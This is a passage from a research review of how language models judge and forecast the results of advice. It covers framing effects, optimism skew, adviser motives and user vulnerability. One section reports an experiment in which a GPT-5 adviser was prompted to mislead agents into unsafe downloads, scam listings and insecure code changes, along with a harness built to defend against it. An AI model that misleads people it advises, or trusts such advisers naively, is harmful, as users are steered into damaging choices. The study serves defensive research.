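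The experiments only indirectly support the idea that a model is more sensitive to a claim's wording when it doesn't know the relevant fact. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B's success at spotting misinformation fell by 12.6 percent on average when it did not already know the fact in question. This shows that knowledge helps a model spot false claims, but not that it makes the model less sensitive to their wording.

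In Bajaj and Tiganj's results, the effect of the expert label was hardly larger on moral questions, where the models' own accuracy was lowest, than on other questions. The models followed wrong experts most often on moral questions, but they also followed other language models more often there. The gap between the two labels was 25 points on moral questions, compared with 21 on reading and 24 on reasoning. Part of the apparent conformity on moral questions is not influence, because a model that would have been wrong anyway counts as having followed the group.

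EoBench includes only facts that each model knew, and Schuster and colleagues' experiment includes only facts that no model could know, so neither can settle the question. A direct test would use the same hedged and assertive wordings for both known and unknown facts and compare the changes in probability. None of these studies reports such a comparison, so the idea remains a plausible inference.

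### Gains and losses

Wording can also affect a model that has all the relevant numbers. "Paint has a 60 percent chance of keeping the wall dry" and "paint has a 40 percent chance of failing to keep the wall dry" describe the same odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) worded 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal matters both ways, with chances of success from 20 to 80 percent. Seven models then recommended the action, advised against it or answered "uncertain".

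The recommendation changed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. The next most common was from "yes" to "uncertain".

| Model | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
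| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for answers to different versions. When the researchers stated both probabilities in the prompt, the rate of changed recommendations fell to 6.7 percent.

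A third of the recommendations changed, but mentioning failure instead of success raised the models' risk ratings for the actions by only 0.29 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings rose most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent, compared with 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. The models had only three possible recommendations, so a small shift can change the answer when a model is close to choosing a different one.

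This experiment isolates wording better than the others on belief and probability because the action, the facts and the odds stay the same. A writer who mentions failure might be hinting that it deserves attention, but that is weak evidence when the prompt gives the exact chance. However, the models did not have to predict an outcome. A judge asked for the probability that the wall will dry could copy 60 percent from one version and subtract 40 from 100 in the other. The framing is more likely to matter when a judge has to say how good or bad the result would be for the user, because the prompt has no number to copy for that question or for the risk rating.

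## Tests for a general lean towards favorable forecasts

A judge may overrate advice before anyone changes its wording, and any style effect adds to that error. In the earlier example, sealing paint works on 40 percent of walls, and painting breaks even at 50 percent. A judge that adds 10 points to every forecast of success would put the paint at 50. If assertive wording adds another 10, the forecast reaches 60 and painting seems worthwhile, although either error alone would only have raised the forecast to the break-even point.

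### Asking about success and failure separately

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried to measure a lean towards favorable forecasts without knowing any actual outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about studying, business, work projects, everyday tasks, health habits and public policy. In one, someone has kept up a new exercise routine for two weeks but has a schedule that sometimes changes. They asked each model for the probability that this person will still be exercising regularly some time later and, in a separate prompt, for the probability that the person will not. The models received no advice to judge, so the benchmark concerns only a lean that exists apart from the effects of how advice is worded.

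A consistent model's two answers add up to 100. The researchers measured the deviation with a score they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The researchers read a positive score as optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models scored positive, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. In checks on a few models, the sign stayed the same when the researchers changed the system prompt or the sampling temperature. Describing the person as a friend who had asked for advice changed the score by less than 2 points, so flattery of the user probably does not explain the scores.

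### Why a positive score need not mean optimism

The formula can also be written as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model scores +10 if it gives success 70 percent and failure 40 percent, or the reverse. If it gives a student an 80 percent chance of passing an exam and a 20 percent chance of failing, it scores zero, even if half of such students fail. The paper opens with a startup that a model rates at 70 percent for success and 15 percent for failure. The score is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though the model rated success almost five times as likely as failure.

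A little algebra shows the general problem. Suppose that the true chance of success is t, that a model's belief is too favorable by g points, and that the model also adds a points to whichever outcome the question names. Then:

P(success) = t + g + a

P(failure) = 100 − t − g + a

Skew = 2a

The optimism, g, cancels out. Skew can reflect optimism only if it affects the two answers unequally, for instance if a model overstates success when asked about success but answers accurately about failure.

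The paper's appendix gives the success and failure answers separately for six models, as distances from 50. The table shows them converted back to average estimates. Its last column averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure) to give one estimate of success for each model.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
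| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Cho and Koshiyama define classical optimism as a success estimate above 50 and a failure estimate below 50, a definition that none of the six models fits. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both estimates and say this is not directional optimism, but their main table still counts the model as optimistic. For Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, the positive score comes entirely from high estimates of failure. Sonnet 4.6, which the paper classes as pessimistic, has a slightly higher combined estimate of success than either.

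The combined estimates cannot show which models are too optimistic, because the scenarios are invented and have no true success rate. An estimate of 47 percent is below the reference point of 50, but it would be too high if 40 percent of such ventures succeed and too low if 55 percent do.

The benchmark does show that a forecast depends on which outcome the question names. GPT-5.4's forecast of success is on average about 10 points higher when a developer asks how likely success is than when the developer asks how likely failure is and subtracts the answer from 100. For the damp wall, "How likely is it to be dry in a year?" and "How likely is it to be still damp?" could therefore lead to different decisions about the same advice. Asking both questions and averaging the two resulting estimates of dryness would help if the model inflates both answers by similar amounts. A researcher who only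 wants to measure the effect of style can ask the same question about every version of the advice, since an offset that is equal across versions cancels out when one forecast is subtracted from another.

The same algebra applies to a smaller test in which seven models rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they recommended an action and, separately, its alternative. Six models had negative Skew, from −13 to −70, which the paper interprets as caution about acting. But Llama 3.3 70B's score of −69.6 means its two ratings averaged about 15 out of 100. It was reluctant to recommend either option, and the score does not show which it favored.

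Developers' training choices affect these scores considerably. The researchers compared 11 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Skew rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models, so a result for one family of models is a poor guide to another. The researchers suggest that rewards for helpfulness raised the skew in the Llama models, but they did not test this.

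### Added context, warnings and base rates

Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence to the scenarios and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 again. A favorable sentence raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavorable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The sentences contained relevant evidence, so these large shifts are not style effects. For example, a founder had ten years of experience in the industry in one version and had never run a startup in another, and a good forecaster would give those two founders different chances.

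The larger response to good news could reflect either a lean towards favorable forecasts or stronger evidence in the favorable sentences, and the researchers had no independent measure of that evidence's strength. In another part of the benchmark, estimates should have moved steadily in one direction as evidence accumulated, but five models broke that order in 28 to 33 percent of the English cases. Models therefore often respond erratically even to relevant evidence.

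A warning about optimism had an unclear effect on GPT-5.4's bias. The researchers told the model that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0 (3.6 points before rounding). The paper compares this fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and concludes that the warning removed about a third of the bias, but the mean estimate and Skew are on different scales. If the mean covers the success and failure questions equally, a fall of 3.6 points lowers Skew by 7.2.

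Even then, a lower mean would not indicate that the warning had worked as intended, because a model that followed it would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, which could leave the mean unchanged. The paper does not report the two kinds of estimate separately for this test, so the result is little evidence either way about whether warnings correct optimism.

The average offset was zero in 15 control items where the prompt gave the probability or made it easy to calculate, as with a graduate program that accepts 25 percent of applicants. The models reported the right figure, which shows that they can treat success and failure as complements when they have a number to work from. This result does not show that a base rate would remove the offset from real forecasts, where the number is only a starting point. For example, a judge told that sealing paint works on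 40 percent of walls still has to estimate how much a leaking gutter lowers that chance.

Some evidence suggests that base rates help with real forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a survey of people who had entered bots in the platform's fall 2025 forecasting tournament. Of the 15 highest-placed prize winners, 40 percent said their bots calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7 percent in the lower half of the winners. The higher-placed bots may also have differed in many other ways, so base rates may not have caused their better scores.

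### Forecasts checked against real events

Only real outcomes can show whether forecasts are too favorable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. The signed error for each question is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 11.8 points, Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.0 and Claude Sonnet by 7.1. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, but Spiro argues that this would have made the errors smaller.

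A "yes" outcome can be good or bad news, because a question can ask about a vaccine or a war. The prompt always asked for the probability that the event would happen, so the errors fit a tendency to overstate the probability of the named outcome as well as they fit optimism. On questions about geopolitics and technology that closed before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated the probabilities by about as much as the models did, though not on questions about health or economics. Spiro infers that the models learned the bias from human writing. The bias may also come from the questions, if forecasting sites tend to ask about striking changes that mostly do not happen.

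Other early results were similar. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), forecasts by twelve models averaged 57 percent on 31 questions, but only 14 of the questions (45 percent) turned out "yes". In a tournament in the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus found that events to which a team of leading bots gave a 29 percent chance happened only 12 percent of the time. Metaculus considered this easy to correct with an adjustment that lowers a 30 percent forecast to 20 percent.

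Not all forecasts err in the favorable direction. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents predicted the results of 104 matches, and their predictions came true more often than their probabilities implied. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were overconfident mainly about events they rated as likely. They were fairly well calibrated on events they put below 10 percent, which suggests that they did not add the same number of points to every forecast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models overestimated how long scientific advances would take, which is an error in the unfavorable direction.

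Forecasting systems have also improved since the early tests. In the spring 2026 tournament described by Metaculus, a team of the best bots came close enough to a team of professional forecasters that the difference was not statistically significant. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots requires a scenario for each outcome and recommends giving extra weight to the status quo. Both instructions could counter a lean toward "yes", but Metaculus's analysis does not show whether the bots' errors leaned that way.

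Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two models with negative Skew, on questions from a set of 3,000 that a prediction market had settled. Both models had slightly better Brier scores than they would have had by always forecasting the overall rate of "yes". The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so these scores cannot be used to test the pessimism that OptimismBench attributes to the two models. Averaging the signed errors of the same forecasts would at least show whether the models underestimate the probability of "yes".

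Experiments on people are closer to advice because they measure how a message affects its recipients. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* covers 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were systematically too large. A judge that made the same error would tend to exaggerate the difference a message makes, though a larger effect is not always a better one.

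The error may depend on what the judge has to predict. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated and real responses to 11 climate-related interventions, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models missed the real effects by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the error of simple statistical baselines. In a closer look at three interventions, GPT-4o-mini tended to overestimate effects on attitudes, while its errors on behavior had no consistent direction. A judge like this might overestimate how many users a message convinces that paint will work, but err in either direction on how many buy it.

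Models can greatly overestimate their own success. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent, whereas people overestimated theirs by 4 percent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62 percent chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures but resolved 10 percent of them. Both results concern models' own work and may not extend to forecasts of how advice will work out for someone else.

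### Separating optimism from the form of the question

A direct test would have the judge forecast both success and failure for events with known results. Suppose that 40 of 100 painted walls dry out, and that the judge's forecasts average 55 percent for a dry wall and 65 percent for a damp one. The true rates are 40 and 60 percent, so the errors are +15 and +5 points. In the earlier equations, a is half the sum of these errors, the 10 points that the judge adds to whichever outcome it is asked about. g is half their difference, the 5 points of optimism. Skew would be +20 and would not measure the optimism.

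*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related test on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, where success is clearly the favorable outcome. Models would see only what was known at the start of each trial and estimate its chance of success. The proposal does not include a matching question about the chance of failure. Without one, if forecasts came out 15 percentage points too high, researchers could not tell how much of the error came from optimism and how much from a tendency to overstate the probability of whatever outcome the question names.

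## Experiments that ask what following a piece of advice is worth

No published experiment appears to change only the wording of advice and then ask a model what would happen to a person who followed it. The closest studies either change something besides the wording or ask the model about something other than the consequences.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of wording. The researchers told models that other physicians had either "ruled out" the right answer to a medical question or considered that it "might not be" the answer. They compared the models' answers to see which version was more misleading, but did not ask the models to forecast the patient's outcome. The two versions also differ in substance, since physicians who have ruled out a disease have presumably tested for it.

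*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varied who disagreed with a model's clinical decision. Pressure from one named physician turned 1.4 percent of correct decisions into wrong ones, and pressure from three turned 22.0 percent, while average confidence fell only from 88 to 85. In another test, GPT-4o corrected 28.3 percent of its wrong decisions in response to authority alone and 93.5 percent when a clinician gave a valid supporting view, so authority had much less effect without a reason. The study again measured decisions, not predictions of their outcomes.

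Zhang and colleagues held an action and its odds fixed while varying whether the user's question described them as a chance of success or of failure. Three annotators, who did not know which version the models had read, rated the replies to the failure version as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23). An assistant's firm tone can therefore come from how the user phrased the question, in which case a judge cannot use it to tell whether the advice is right.

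### Recommendations from people with something to gain

Bajaj and Tiganj only asked models to choose between two answers. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how good a recommended option is, which is closer to a forecast. The scenarios came from finance, real estate and medicine. The option stayed the same, but the person recommending it ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and stood to earn between nothing and $1,000 from the recommendation.

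A good judge should discount some of these recommendations. A stranger who earns $1,000 for recommending a fund, whether it is good or bad, will recommend a bad one almost as readily as a good one, so the recommendation is very weak evidence of quality. Assertive wording from an assistant that is always assertive is weak evidence for the same reason. To work out how large the discount should be, the researchers asked each language model how much it trusted each person and how attractive it found each payment, then used a Bayesian model to calculate the quality ratings that those answers implied. They compared these with the ratings the language model actually gave.

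The correlation between implied and actual ratings was 0.79 to 0.91 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. It was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The consistency almost disappeared with real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel benefited from the deal. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's motives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even with that instruction, the ratings were usually less consistent for the longest transcripts than for the shortest.

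The contrast may exaggerate how much worse the models did on real text. In the scenarios, a model rated all sixteen combinations of person and payment in one conversation, which made the differences between them obvious, but it rated each sponsorship separately. The sponsorships also probably differed less in motive, because a company had paid for every one, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The researchers compared the ratings with the models' other answers, not with the products' real quality, so a low correlation doesn't show that the models overrated the products.

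### Agents with a helpful or a misleading adviser

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, come closest to outcome prediction, because they asked models to value an advised action before seeing its result. Their six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, acted as agents in three tasks:

- Find a safe download of a video game by following links between websites, some of which carry viruses.
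- Pick the best of four online listings for an item, such as a car or a phone, and avoid a scam.
- Pick the one proposed code change out of four that safely fixes a security flaw.

GPT-5 acted as the adviser and wrote one or two sentences before each decision. The researchers prompted it either to help or to mislead, and told it to give reasons rather than simply ask for trust. The agents learned only that the recommendation came from another player.

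The advice on a 1969 Camaro shows how the adviser could use the same fact to help or mislead. One listing offered a convertible at about half the price of two others. The helpful message urged caution because of the low price, while the misleading message presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

The table shows how often the agents succeeded and the average value they gave to the advised action. A value of 1 means the action would serve the goal as well as possible, and −1 means it would work completely against the goal.

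| Task | Problems | Success alone | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice | Value of misleading action | Value of helpful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% | −0.619 | +0.049 |
| Listings | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% | −0.477 | +0.645 |
| Code changes | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% | −0.323 | +0.917 |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% | −0.473 | +0.537 |

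Misleading advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average. With the listings, the agents did slightly worse than random choice would have. Yet when asked to value the same kind of advice, all six models rated misleading actions well below helpful ones. They gave misleading actions the lowest values in the website task, where misleading advice also lowered success the most. Part of that drop may come from the number of steps, because the adviser had a new chance to mislead at every link.

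The models therefore had much of the information they needed to reject the bad advice. Their answers to a direct question about consequences reflected it, but their choices did not. Robinson and colleagues attribute the bad choices to naive trust in the adviser. They suggest that training on human ratings may have caused this trust, but did not test the idea.

The paper does not specify whether the models could read the adviser's message when they valued the action. If they saw only the action, they may have judged better because nobody was trying to persuade them, and the question about consequences may have contributed little. Asking for the value both with and without the message would separate these two explanations and show how much the message changes the predicted value of the same action.

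The results provide little evidence about tone, because helpful and misleading advisers recommended different actions and both wrote assertively in the examples that the paper prints. The misleading messages about code were also less direct. GPT-5 had instructions to argue against the best change, and in the printed example it criticized all four changes, so an agent had to guess which one it favored. That may be why misleading advice did less damage in the code task.

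The samples were also small. Each website problem accounts for 25 percentage points of an agent's score, so Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75 percent to 0 is a difference of three problems. The agents could also inspect the listings and the code themselves. A judge predicting whether a painted wall will dry usually can't inspect the gutter, so asking it about consequences can bring out less knowledge.

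### A harness that decides when to trust the adviser

Robinson and colleagues then built a "vigilance harness", a set of extra queries and calculations around the agent. It keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ, which lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. For each decision, it works as follows:

1. One query reduces the adviser's message to a bare action, such as "choose listing C".
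2. A query in a separate conversation, without the message, estimates the value v of that action from −1 to 1.
3. Another separate query asks the model what it would do without any advice.
4. The harness uses v to update λ.
5. If the advised action and the model's own choice differ, the harness takes the advised action only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

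The update in step 4 treats a valuable action as a sign of a helpful adviser:

b = (1 + v) / 2

p = bλ / (bλ + (1 − b)(1 − λ))

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

Here b is the likelihood of a helpful adviser given v, and p is the result of Bayes' rule. The last line moves λ only part of the way toward p, and moves it less when v is close to zero. The table shows the result of a single message for a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time on its own.

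| Value of advised action (v) | p | New λ | Choice if τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.41 | The model's own |
| +0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | The model's own |
| +0.95 | 0.975 | 0.73 | The adviser's |

The rule is cautious. In the middle row, the harness rejects the advised action even though the model rates it as good. A second message with a value of 0.8 would raise λ to 0.77, and the harness would then follow the adviser. The harness never gets an estimate of the value of the model's own choice, so it cannot compare the two actions and take the one with the higher value.

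With a misleading adviser, the harness raised average success from 31 to 67 percent, close to what the models achieved alone. A simpler remedy, telling the models in the prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, raised it to 49 percent but had almost no effect on the code task. With a helpful adviser, the harness lowered success by 17 points and the prompt lowered it by 16. The harness also used more tokens on average, so it would usually cost more to run.

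Based on the averages across all three tasks, the harness does better than taking no precautions only if fewer than about 68 percent of advisers are helpful. The choice of τ also matters. In the listings and code tasks, an agent makes one choice per problem, and the results suggest that λ resets to 0.5 for each one. If so, a harness with τ set to 0.5 follows the adviser whenever the estimated value is above zero. The next table averages those two tasks and assumes that half of all advisers mislead.

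| Rule | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 31% | 95% | 63% |
| Ignore the adviser | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Harness, τ set to the model's own success rate | 65% | 78% | 71% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% | 77% |

Trusting the value estimate directly gave the best average, which is good evidence that the estimates contained useful information. But it failed in the website task, where success with a helpful adviser fell to 33 percent. The models' estimates for even the right links there averaged barely above zero, so a cut-off at zero rejected a lot of good advice. A developer who uses predicted values this way has to check where the line between good and bad actions falls in each task.

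The harness was also weaker in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. The models estimated the value of bad moves less accurately there, and when the advice was misleading, the simple warning worked better than the harness.

Step 2 leaves out the message, so an assertive tone can affect the estimated value only by changing the action extracted in step 1. But leaving out the message also removes any facts the adviser supplied. If an adviser has seen the gutter and reports that someone has repaired it, a judge given only "use sealing paint" lacks the most useful part of the advice.

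### Advice that suits some users and harms others

A judge can also lack facts about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied user welfare safety, their term for how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions about health and money, such as how to lose weight without a gym. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated each answer for the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of its safeguards, and combined these ratings into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

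The judge rated each answer once without any information about the user and again with profiles of possible users. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, ill and isolated. The answers, including the recommended action and its wording, were the same in every condition.

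| Advice | Model that wrote it | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

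Without a profile, the judge rated the advice at about 5, or "safe". With the profiles of highly vulnerable users, it rated the same advice at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few problems, it rated the advice slightly less safe without a profile than with one. The judge seems to have scored the advice as if for a fairly ordinary user when it had no profile, and that score was most misleading for highly vulnerable users.

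One profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer about losing weight recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist. This is sensible for most people but could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder. The answer did advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only after all the instructions.

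The other published case is less clear. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer recommends putting it in a savings account while he thinks. The researchers call this harmful because the card charges over 20 percent interest and the account pays about 4. At those rates, saving $3,500 instead of paying off the card costs him about $47 a month. But the answer's next step is to build an emergency fund and pay off high-interest debt, so the harm depends on whether and how soon he pays off the card. The researchers expect the answer's technical terms to delay him, which is a prediction about adherence.

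The judge's instructions probably account for some of the gap. The version with profiles allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for those with strong resources. That could explain the whole rise for low-vulnerability users, but only about half of the two-point fall for highly vulnerable ones. Both versions also told the judge to consider extreme scores before scoring, but one described 1 and 2 as very dangerous and the other described them as very safe. The more detailed scales that followed should have limited the confusion this caused.

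Kempermann and colleagues also had no expert ratings or real outcomes to check the scores against. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size, because advice to cut calories is riskier for someone recovering from anorexia.

The safety score also reflects more than the predicted outcome, because the instructions let the judge add a point for good safeguards. An answer could gain from its warnings even if the user ignored them. Cautious wording might therefore raise the safety score, although hedges lowered scores in EMBER and in the interview study. A judge with no profile has little besides the text to go on, which could make it more sensitive to wording. Testing that would require hedged and assertive versions of the same answer, each rated with and without a profile.

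Users could supply some of the missing facts themselves, so in a second experiment the researchers added to the question one, three or five details about the user, such as income, debt or health, and had the models answer again. They chose either the details professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention. The choice made no significant difference, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily. For highly vulnerable users, scores from the judge with the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, but the judge without the profile still rated the answers about one point higher.

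## Predictions compared with what later happened

A research idea is a kind of advice because it recommends a method. Once someone has tested the method, researchers can check a forecast of how well it would work against the result. Most experiments on wording have no such result, so they can only show that two forecasts disagree.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Each pair comes from a paper that tested both ideas on the same benchmarks, and the winner is the idea that did better on most of them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Every test pair includes an idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the result was unlikely to be in that data.

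The trained model, which could also search older papers, picked the winner in 77 percent of the test pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 29 times (64.4 percent), while the majority vote of five specialists was right 22 times (48.9 percent). Counting only the best specialist on each topic, the humans were right 27 times. The sample is too small to show that the model is better than the best specialists, but it suggests that even informed readers can tell little from an idea's description about how well it will do.

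Without training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model picked the winner both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25 percent, so the paper may be too harsh in equating 52 percent with random guessing. The untrained model may have had some ability to predict the winner but often changed its answer when the order changed.

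In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, trained much smaller models and used the same strict scoring. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Language-processing ideas | Ideas from other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
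| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1 | 46.0 | not reported |

After training on known results, Qwen3, a small model, did much better than GPT-5 in language processing, the field it was trained on, but only as well or slightly better in other fields. Memorization may explain part of the difference. The language-processing test includes ideas as old as those in the training set, so some of the results may have appeared in text Qwen3 had already been trained on, while the test on other fields used papers from 2024 or later.

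### Surface features of the winning idea

Both teams checked whether their trained models relied on surface features, such as length. They split the test pairs by whether the feature favored the winner or the loser. A model that always picked the longer description would be right every time in one group and wrong every time in the other.

Wen and colleagues found that their forecaster's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and that the forecaster had a slight bias toward longer ideas. They then had a language model compare ideas the forecaster preferred with ideas it rejected and suggest how they differed, which produced 289 usable features. On average across these features, the forecaster was right in 81.3 percent of pairs where the feature favored the winner and in 68.5 percent of the other pairs.

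The researchers call this bias slight and possibly justified. A gap of almost 13 points is not trivial, but they had searched for features that the forecaster favored. Some of those features are also real evidence. If specialized methods usually beat general ones, a good forecaster should favor them, although it will then do worse on the exceptions. The average feature must have pointed to the winner in roughly two thirds of the pairs for overall accuracy to be 77 percent.

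Most of these features describe the method, such as its complexity or use of mathematics. A few concern presentation, including how detailed the description was. The forecaster was right in 77.9 percent of pairs where the winner had the more detailed description and in 70.6 percent of the other pairs.

In another test, the researchers added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and accuracy did not drop noticeably. In *The Silent Judge*, by contrast, GPT-4o favored answers labeled as an expert's, though it was rating explanations and had no special training.

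None of this is good evidence about assertive or hedged wording, because the forecaster never read the inventors' prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had summarized every idea in a standard format and left out the results. Where a paper described a rival method briefly or unfairly, the summary was based on the rival's original paper instead. Mule and colleagues also had a language model write the descriptions, without names, dates or results. This rewriting probably removed most boasts and hedges. Longer summaries are also likely to describe methods with more parts, so the length tests partly measure the effect of substance.

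Mule and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wording when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro paraphrase each winning idea without changing its method or result. The trained models' accuracy barely changed. But the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning, not to sound more confident, and the models only had to choose a winner, so a small shift in their confidence could go undetected.

They did find a bias toward newer ideas. On the easiest pairs, where one idea had won by a wide margin, all but one of the trained models were clearly more accurate when the newer idea had won. The researchers point out that newer ideas are often stronger and that the easy pairs were unevenly divided. The model trained to reason before choosing often justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. It also performed best on the two unfamiliar sets of pairs,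 so this habit may have improved its accuracy.

### Forecasts by current models

Newer models can predict some results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds, and ran each change once. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code, the proposal and the edited code. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes. The least accurate model, Kimi K3, did so for 69 percent.

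The proposals are useful for testing the effect of attractive writing, although the researchers did not design them for that purpose. The researchers asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, but told the writer to justify each change as a supporter would, without hinting at whether it would help or hurt. The harmful changes therefore sounded as promising as the others. The forecasters were still right about most of the harmful changes, perhaps because they could inspect the code. Without the edited code, the three strongest models' predictions were less accurate, though mostly by no more than the margin of error.

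The predictions showed no sign of a general bias toward good outcomes. For changes that had no effect, the predicted effects averaged close to zero. Models also didn't predict better outcomes for their own proposals than other models predicted for those proposals.

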